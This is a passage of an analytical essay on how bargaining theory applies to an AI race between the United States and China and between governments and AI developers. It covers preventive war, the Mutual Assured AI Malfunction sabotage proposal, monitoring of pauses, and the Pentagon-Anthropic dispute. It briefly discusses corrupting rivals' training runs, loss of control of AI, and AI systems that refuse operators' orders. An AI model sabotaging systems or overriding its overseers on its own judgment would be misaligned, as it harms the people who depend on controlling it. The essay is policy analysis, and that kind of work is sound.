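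The table assumes that each side values every extra unit equally. A government that mainly wanted its citizens to be prosperous might be content with a small share of a prize 100 times as large, and would then have much less reason to fight. One that cared about its security or its rank among other states would be harder to satisfy.

Powell suggested that differences in economic growth have shifted military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, though he admitted that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. If two equal economies grow at 3% and 6%, the faster one's share of their combined output rises by only about 0.7 percentage points a year. In the earlier example of a leader outgrowing a follower, the leader's share rose from 86% to 98% in the last three years, or about 4 points a year. Even that would be modest next to the losses from a war that destroyed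 a fifth of everything, but the shift would continue, which is the case Krainin describes. Shares of output are also a poor guide to who would win a war. A sudden military advantage, such as a reliable way to disarm a rival, would fit Powell's condition much better.

### Evidence from history and the laboratory

Preventive motives seem to have been common among the great powers. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between them from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon allow it to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could have broken up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

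Fearon did not conclude that German leaders' fear of decline caused the war by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear probably made them more willing to risk war. Making a rival that fears decline more willing to take that risk may be the most realistic way for a lead in AI to contribute to a war.

Most historical crises involve both a commitment problem and some misjudgement, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The political scientist Kai Quek separated them in the laboratory in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). Participants bargained for money under payoffs copied from the theoretical models, and Quek varied whether they faced a commitment problem and whether they had private information. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. Quek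 also found support for the theory in Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Losing a few dollars is very different from losing a war, but the experiments at least show that people respond to the incentive the commitment problem creates. They also suggest that giving rivals better information about each other would not be enough to keep the peace.

### What a follower could do

The simplest response to a growing lead is to attack it, which is more tempting the less the attacker would lose. If each side would lose c by fighting, peace in the original two-year example requires q to be at least 0.4 − 2c. When c is 0.01, q must be at least 0.38. When c is 0.2 or more, a deal is possible however far the declining side is going to fall. Each side would lose far more than 0.2 of almost any prize in a nuclear war, so the commitment problem is more likely to lead to small, deniable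 attacks than to open war.

Attacks that take few resources, such as bombing a data centre or corrupting a training run, are also less conclusive than the wars in the examples, where the winner takes the prize for good. They only delay the leader, who still has its researchers and their knowledge. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) made a similar objection to the whole theory, that it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. They modelled war as a series of battles with chances to settle throughout. If an attack leaves the leader able to rebuild, the follower will face the same problem again in a few months.

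The follower would then have to keep attacking. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how costs like these can lead to war, because a state may prefer to fight once if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. For example, if sabotage costs the follower 0.1 a year and a decisive war would cost it 0.3, the war costs less if the sabotage has to last more than three years. The same reasoning applies to an expensive race that the follower has to run just to avoid falling further behind.

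Some attacks work only for the side that moves first. Fearon showed that no deal is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state would win with probability 0.8 by attacking first and 0.5 by waiting to be attacked, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the combined cost of 0.2. Powell treats this as another case of a rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back gives its rival the better odds. A hidden flaw in a rival's command network could create a first-strike advantage. But Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first, they did not conclude that this made war inevitable.

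Stealing the leader's technology usually takes fewer resources than destroying it, and it makes the shift in power smaller. In the two-year example, theft that kept the follower's chance at 0.3 instead of 0.1 would make peace possible. Leaks can therefore help prevent a war. A leader that improves its security keeps more of its advantage but also gives the follower a stronger reason to attack.

Followers could also form a coalition. On the estimates given earlier, partners who doubled China's supply of chips would shorten the American lead by a little over three months. Such a coalition would be hard to assemble because several of the countries most important to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Japan, are American allies. It would also be hard to hold together, because the leader could offer individual members good access to its AI, and each one that accepted would give the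 rest less reason to hold out. The members would have their own commitment problem, since whichever of them hosted the joint project could keep the results. In a fast takeoff, the shift in power might be over before they resolved this.

The remaining possibility is for the follower to concede early, while it still has something to bargain with. This works best when the concession does not make the leader stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A follower that gave up its own AI programme or its best chipmaking machines would have the same worry. Offering money or access to its markets would be safer, though a leader with the best AI could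 turn money into more chips. Fearon found that bargaining over sources of power leads to war only if the states cannot transfer them in small enough pieces. Chips and access to models are easier to divide than islands, so a gradual exchange might work where a single large concession would not.

### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and have good reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman expect that China would act before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. They cite a war game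 about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals did not know how important superintelligence was, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but its energy use, buildings and supply chains would make that difficult. Its rivals might also hold off if they believed they were likely to win, but then the race would be very close, and the leader would not have the comfortable margin that people who favour racing usually promise. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the United States gains little by racing if China can steal the technology, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

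This argument works well against anyone who holds both assumptions, as Katzke and Futerman intend. It applies much less to a government that wants better AI for economic reasons, or one that thinks a rival's nuclear weapons would survive whatever the AI could do. A follower could also steal only some of the technology, stay a few months behind, and decide that this is tolerable. The current gap between American and Chinese developers looks like this.

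Katzke and Futerman describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each state would race if the other raced but, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, would rather hold back if the other did. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their printed table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the one that races. Holding back would then always be the better choice, so these two figures are presumably the wrong way round. If they are swapped, a state that expects its rival to hold back with probability t has an expected payoff of 10t from holding back and 2t + (1 − t) from racing. It should hold back if t is at least 1/9, or about 11%.

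The threshold is low because winning the race is worth only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, t would have to be at least 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman value victory so little because the winner might lose control of its AI, have to fight a war first, or see a few people seize power at home. Aligned AI removes the first danger. A government confident in its alignment methods and its own institutions could reasonably value winning much more, and would then need to trust its rival much more before holding back.

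### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack as a source of stability. The scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none of them tries.

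If believable, the scheme's threat of sabotage would work much like the commitment that Fearon's declining state lacks. Fearon noted that if the declining side could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to attack now. The threat would also improve the follower's position in ordinary bargaining. In the earlier example, where the leader would get 60 without a deal and the follower 10, sabotage that cut the leader's 60 to 30 would change the split from 75–25 to 60–40.

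But the threat has to be believable, and many doubt that it would be. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme at all.

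The follower may also notice a takeoff too late to stop it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company can develop its best models for months before outsiders know they exist. If a takeoff lasts three months and the follower needs two to notice it and decide what to do, sabotage has one month to work. A careful follower would therefore have to act on early, ambiguous signs, and might attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. A takeoff lasting several years would leave time for warnings and smaller attacks, so the scheme suits slow takeoffs better, although the danger it is meant to prevent is greater in fast ones.

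Both sides can also sabotage each other. If each delays the other by four months, both arrive later and the lead is unchanged. The delay would still help the follower if it used the time to hide its weapons or negotiate.

Governments may also be less willing to attack than these arguments imply. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) and Wildeford and Delaney's article. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, which is still a theoretical possibility, as science fiction.

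They do not think this settles the matter. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again to prevent its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI was obviously undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. An AI race would raise the stakes there and make a crisis more likely to turn into a war, even if no one chose to launch a preventive attack on a rival's data centres.

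### Not knowing who is ahead

Doubt about whether a takeoff is coming makes the follower less tempted to attack. Suppose the follower thinks there is a probability s that it will have no chance of winning a war next year, and that otherwise its chance will stay at 70%. In the two-year example with a constant prize, peace is possible if s is at most about 71%. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence put s close to zero.

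But this margin almost disappears when the prize is growing. If next year's prize is ten times as large as this year's, peace is possible only if s is no more than about 7%. Even Erdil, a sceptic, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. His forecast is not the same as s, since the leader might not be able to disarm anyone, and the explosion might not come in a single year. Still, a follower that took such forecasts seriously and expected enormous gains could be tempted to attack long before it was sure that it was losing. Its view could also change quickly, because a single convincing demonstration might persuade it that a theoretical possibility had become likely.

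Uncertainty about the present balance has a different effect. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war that would cost it 10% of the prize's value, each will insist on at least 60% of the prize, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia refused to compromise because it believed Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew its chances were higher than Russia thought, but it could not convince Russia of this, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work.

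An AI leader with unreleased models would be in a worse position than Japan. If it hides them, the follower will probably underestimate it and refuse its terms. If it demonstrates them, the follower may accept those terms, but it also learns how quickly it is falling behind. Japan already had its strength, but the leader would still be gaining much of its own, so proof of its progress could persuade the follower to attack at once.

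Each side's beliefs about the future matter as much as its beliefs about the present. If both sides expect to be ahead in two years, neither sees itself as declining, so both would rather wait than fight. Katzke and Futerman described this kind of close race. But neither side is likely to make concessions while it waits, and one of them will eventually discover that it was wrong. The worst case is that both believe they are falling behind, which could easily happen if each keeps its best models secret and assumes the other is hiding something better. Both would then have a reason to attack, even if their programmes were equal.

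## Whether rival states can make a division hold

A follower has much less reason to attack if it trusts the leader to leave it alone later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the policy researchers Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could earn that trust if it seemed likely to gain a DSA. The United States would promise not to use its advantage to threaten another state's survival, but it could still outgrow, outsell and bargain hard with other states. Patell and Guest think this promise would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal rival would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

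Rivals may not care whether the most capable AI belongs to the government or to a company. When DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power. A promise that covered only the government's systems may therefore not reassure them.

### Why rivals may doubt a sincere promise

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties in making a division hold. In the power shift problem, a penalty large enough to restrain the leader today looks trivial once AI has made the leader far richer and stronger. In the type shift problem, the leader's intentions change. The officials who promised the division may leave office, and those who stay may want different things once domination is within reach.

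In the two-year example, the declining side preferred to attack because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.1. Suppose the rising side would lose an extra amount, m, as a penalty for breaking its promise and fighting next year. It would then settle for m less, and the declining side could get up to 1.2 + m from peace, compared with 1.3 from attacking. A penalty of 0.1 would be enough. But if next year's prize is ten times as large, attacking is worth 7.6 and peace is worth at most 2.1 + m, so the penalty has to be 5.5, more than five times everything the two sides have to divide this year.

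States usually make promises believable by accepting some cost. The four kinds differ in when the state pays.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's territory |
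| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping the promise | Chips held by a third country |

Troops and bases are standard examples of costly signals in military crises, where a state wants to show that it will fight, but they do not help a state show that it will hold back. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding war until it has a DSA, so it would accept any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would, and then dominate its rivals.

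In Patell and Guest's formal model, a public pledge works only if breaking it would hurt an aggressive government at least as much as domination would benefit it. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that severe. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

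### Collateral, and removing the option

Reducible costs can be made much larger. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay there indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money would have to be returned by some date, after which the United States would be free to attack. But the collateral would have to grow as AI made everything else more valuable. A leader with a DSA might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

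Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination impossible instead of giving the leader more to lose by attempting it. The leader's AI systems could lack the necessary abilities, or could refuse to help even when their operator asked. Solving alignment is of limited help, because the rival is worried about what the operator will intend later. The guarantee needs AI that would keep refusing even if a future government ordered it to help, and the same technology could lock in much worse rules than respect for sovereignty.

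The rival would also need evidence that the leader had no hidden AI system without the guarantee, and that each system would pass the guarantee on to its successors. Even then, an AI that refused to design weapons might make a scientific discovery that human engineers could use to build them. Preventing this could mean giving up much useful research.

Weapons could have similar limits. An "active shield" would fire only in response to an attack, but the leader might fake an attack to trigger it. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location. A mechanism could also shut down the leader's own data centres if the leader launches a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic penalty, with United Nations sanctions returning after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.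 A false alarm that disabled a country's AI would do much more damage than one that restored sanctions.

Changes to domestic law are more realistic but offer weaker guarantees. Congress could, for example, demand earlier notice of covert operations. The wording would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a first strike by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

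Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were certain that the United States would get a DSA and want to use it, reassuring them would be very difficult. It might take major technical breakthroughs and many overlapping policies. Restraint is much more likely to work if rivals doubt that a DSA is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise of restraint only has to last until then.

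In the earlier example with a tenfold prize, peace was possible if the follower saw no more than about a 7% chance of losing everything. Suppose it thinks each of the three doubtful steps has a 50% chance of happening. Its estimated chance of losing everything is then 12.5%, so it would rather attack. If restraint measures cut the chance that the leader would use a DSA to 25%, the overall chance falls to about 6%, and the two sides can make a deal even though the follower is not completely convinced.

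A believable promise not to harm the follower would also reduce the leader's bargaining power. In the earlier table of Nash splits, the leader's share would fall from 75 to 50 of the 100, because the follower would be left at 10 rather than −40 without a deal. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the US go further and commit to sharing benefits as well as respecting sovereignty, so that other countries feel less need to race.

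### A pause with a clock

Rivals could instead agree to stop the balance of power from shifting. If both pause development, the follower does not have to trust a much stronger leader later, but each side must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how much time they would have.

In Gan's model the follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion:

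follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so a follower that has closed half the gap gets only half as much from the leader. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch a halted leader.

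If both sides pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan's "response window" is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. Powell's condition for unavoidable conflict involves a rise in what one side can secure for itself. That rise is hard to see here because the capability gap does not change.

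Gan then considers whether both sides would pay for enough monitoring. In the worked example, each side gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from either an open race or cheating that the other side catches in time. Cheating therefore has no higher expected payoff than respecting the pause if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the window shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring, which costs more.

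| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Each side's payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Since an open race is worth 1.0, the two sides can sustain the pause until month 18.9, or only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it until month 31.8, by which time too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If it cost twice as much, they would not agree to the pause.

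### What Gan assumed

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lag, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, setting the rate of diffusion to match. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative and not based on evidence. The model does show that the window shrinks as long as chips accumulate, but the dates depend on the chosen inputs. If computing power doubled every three months, the last date would again be month 10.9.

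Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. But in the model, even if the leader waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The example may underestimate China's research speed. Gan's follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed. 80,000 Hours estimates that China has a sixteenth of the leader's chips. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, so China would work at 25% of the leader's speed. In Gan's closest case, 27%, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and the pause lasts only until month 8. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two sides could not start a pause without cheaper monitoring.

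How long the pause can last also depends on how the gains are divided. The main example gives each side half of the strategic control at stake, both under the pause and in a race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to 10.8. At 60% it falls to 2.9. If instead a race would still split control evenly but the agreement gave the follower 55%, the same formulas imply that the pause would last until about month 25. If the agreement gave the follower 60%, the leader would be the one tempted to cheat, and the pause could not start.

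The model also suggests that successful alignment would make a pause harder to sustain. Of the 1.5 that each side gains by avoiding a race, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, including loss of control of AI. If that risk were zero, each side would gain only 0.6, and successful cheating would be worth 4.2 while the pause would be worth 2.8. The two sides could then agree only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of Gan's figure. Governments that trust their AI would need another reason to hold back, such as avoiding a war.

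### Plan A

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), is a much more detailed proposal. It is a recommendation to the United States and China, not a forecast. In its scenario, the two countries strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A slower shift in power is easier to bargain over, as the four-year example showed, but both sides have to keep the deal throughout.

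Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and then move the chips into data centres that each side could audit. Companies could keep training and selling AI up to a capability ceiling. Both countries would raise that ceiling together until the mid-2030s, when they would pause at about the level of the best human experts.

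The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a DSA. Gan's equations give a similar result. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips and added no more would have about 12% of its full research speed, and would need nearly 12 years to make the progress it could make in its first 12 months at full speed. So in Gan's model, a cheating country would advance quickly if it could use all its chips, but very slowly if it could use only a small hidden stock.

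A country could still seize its declared data centres openly. To discourage this, the scenario in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* has each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily capture them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Both hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep them from its rival. This combines the use of chips as collateral with the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

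*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might collapse the deal on purpose, because its rival would lose more. The threat to destroy everyone's chips is also less clear than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether a particular AI project was dangerous enough to justify carrying out the threat.

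### How Plan A would divide the gains

Plan A covers how to keep the United States and China level in much more detail than what each would receive. The shared ceiling and open research would remove most of the American lead, so the AI Futures Project expects China to agree, since a guaranteed tie is better than losing. It also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would give up the most.

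In the scenario, equal AI would not guarantee equal power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about nine times as much as China's over ten years. Astral Codex Ten describes a remedy in which countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. The economy would still roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. If both economies grew at the same rate, their relative sizes would stay as they were when the deal began.

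Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because these countries could do little with AI on their own. The two powers could therefore reduce that share later. But some of these countries may have more power than the plan assumes, since it needs Taiwan's chip factories to cooperate.

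The deal's weakest part is how it settles disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. Under the general rule, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally exist to replace such bargaining with a procedure, and that governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without one. One of the scenario's creators replied that even an agreement without such a procedure would be much better than no agreement, and invited better suggestions.

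The review also doubts that China would think it needs the deal. China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI is fatal. The reply was that a country has more reason to want a deal when it is falling behind, so the United States might want one more if China caught up. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time, and a country that expects to win has little reason to accept a tie.

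The plan's longest-lasting division is of resources in space. In its epilogue everyone receives a claim on them and may sell it, so people who were rich before advanced AI could end up owning most of them permanently. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people took control. It suggests banning sales or handing out most of the claims later. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A* announcement thought there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. The scheme's designers worried that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the takeoff competing for that power instead of cooperating.

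### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Actual talks have gone nowhere near this far. Xi visited Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments said they would create a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Their militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Such channels could help keep a misunderstanding from turning into an attack, but they do not limit what either side may build.

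President Trump ruled out such limits at the time. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. In its statement, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for "strategic stability" between the countries. The White House had not released its own account by the following day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

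The more specific commitments come from what American officials said afterwards. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

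| Meeting | In official statements | Only in spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November | No slowing down and no sharing of American technology (Trump) |
| Shenzhen, November | More cooperation on AI (Chinese statement) | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) |

None of these commitments covers the division of gains, which the United States and China are bargaining over through trade. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened to retaliate, and it could again restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

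The type shift problem is already visible. Trump told Xi that the two countries would have no trouble while both men stayed in power, which offers little reassurance about their successors. Trump's party had lost control of both houses of Congress two weeks earlier, and one analyst told CNA that he now had less room to deliver what he promised. Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Patell and Guest's proposal to hold chips as collateral would both require American companies to do so.

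## How gains are split between developers, their government and the public

A government can promise a rival part of the gains from AI only if it can get them from the companies that own the models. In the United States those companies are private, so the gains also have to be divided at home between the developers, the government and the public. The government looks by far the strongest of the three because it has courts, police and an army, but using them against a developer could destroy much of what the government wants.

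### What each side could do alone

A government can tax a developer, regulate it, stop buying from it or refuse it export licences. Together with local authorities, it also decides whether new data centres get land and electricity. In the November 2026 midterms, voters considered roughly 45 local measures on data centres and passed about 33 that restrict them, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, not AI itself, but the restrictions affect developers in much the same way. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing power, which requires building data centres.

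A developer has the models, the staff who know how to improve them, and customers outside the government. It can refuse to serve an agency or forbid some uses, which hurts the agency more once it has built its work around the model. If several companies offer similar models, though, the agency can switch.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government and a developer could produce 100 by cooperating, and that the developer would earn 40 from private customers without a deal. How much the government could get without this developer depends on its other options.

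| Situation | Government without a deal | Split (government / developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers with similar models | 50 | 55 / 45 |
| One developer far ahead | 10 | 35 / 65 |
| One developer far ahead, but a takeover would be worth 60 | 10, or 60 after a takeover | 60 / 40 |

The first two rows use Nash's rule. In the third row, a takeover would end the talks for good, so it is an outside option in Muthoo's sense, and the developer has to match its value.

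In a slow takeoff, rivals have time to produce similar models and the government has time to write laws, so the outcome in the first row is more likely. A fast takeoff could put one developer far ahead before the government understands what it can do. The developer then does very well, unless the government is able and willing to take it over.

The value to a government of seizing a developer can also change during a takeoff. If it did so today, many researchers might resign, and rivals would soon overtake what was left. Once AI does most of the research, the government would mainly need the weights and the data centres, so resignations would matter less. Automating research therefore makes a developer less dependent on its staff, but also easier to take over.

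### Shares the government demanded in 2025

In August 2025 the Trump administration asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of the revenue from their future chip sales in China. In April the government had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export rules, and Nvidia needed a licence to sell it. President Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down to 15%. AMD, a smaller chip designer, accepted the same terms.

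Without a licence Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China, so an even split of the surplus would have given the government half the profit. It asked for 15% of revenue, which was about a fifth of the gross profit if the H20 earned Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75%. One likely reason it asked for less than half is that blocking the sales would have worked against the administration's stated aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The deal was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

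There was little revenue to share because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

In the same month as the H20 deal, the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. Most of the money was grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign.

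These deals took weeks and needed no new law, so a government can move quickly when a company already needs something from it. They were easy to make because Intel was short of money and Nvidia wanted a market that only the US government could reopen. A leading AI developer is in a stronger position and would be hard to tempt with a grant. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

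Influence can also be informal. Huang resigned from Nvidia during a scandal in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive who owes his job partly to the president may be more willing to accommodate him, though the president may also become more protective of the company.

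### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense was worth up to $200 million, about four days of the company's revenue in early 2026. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and negotiations broke down. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal court ruled was unlawful retaliation (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026).

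On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told all military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. His order threatened far more of Anthropic's business than its own military contract, since many large companies do some work for the military.

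Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that federal judge Rita Lin later pointed out that this proposal treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat. But the two make sense together as bargaining moves, because compulsion would have given the government the model without Anthropic's consent, and the designation made refusal expensive.

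| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's order and Hegseth's designation |
| 3 March | The Pentagon bars Anthropic under two separate laws |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the government's measures while the case continues |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law |
| 18 November | The government asks the full appeals court not to rehear the case |

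Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and the appeals court did not dispute this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, while the appeals court read the law in its own case as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

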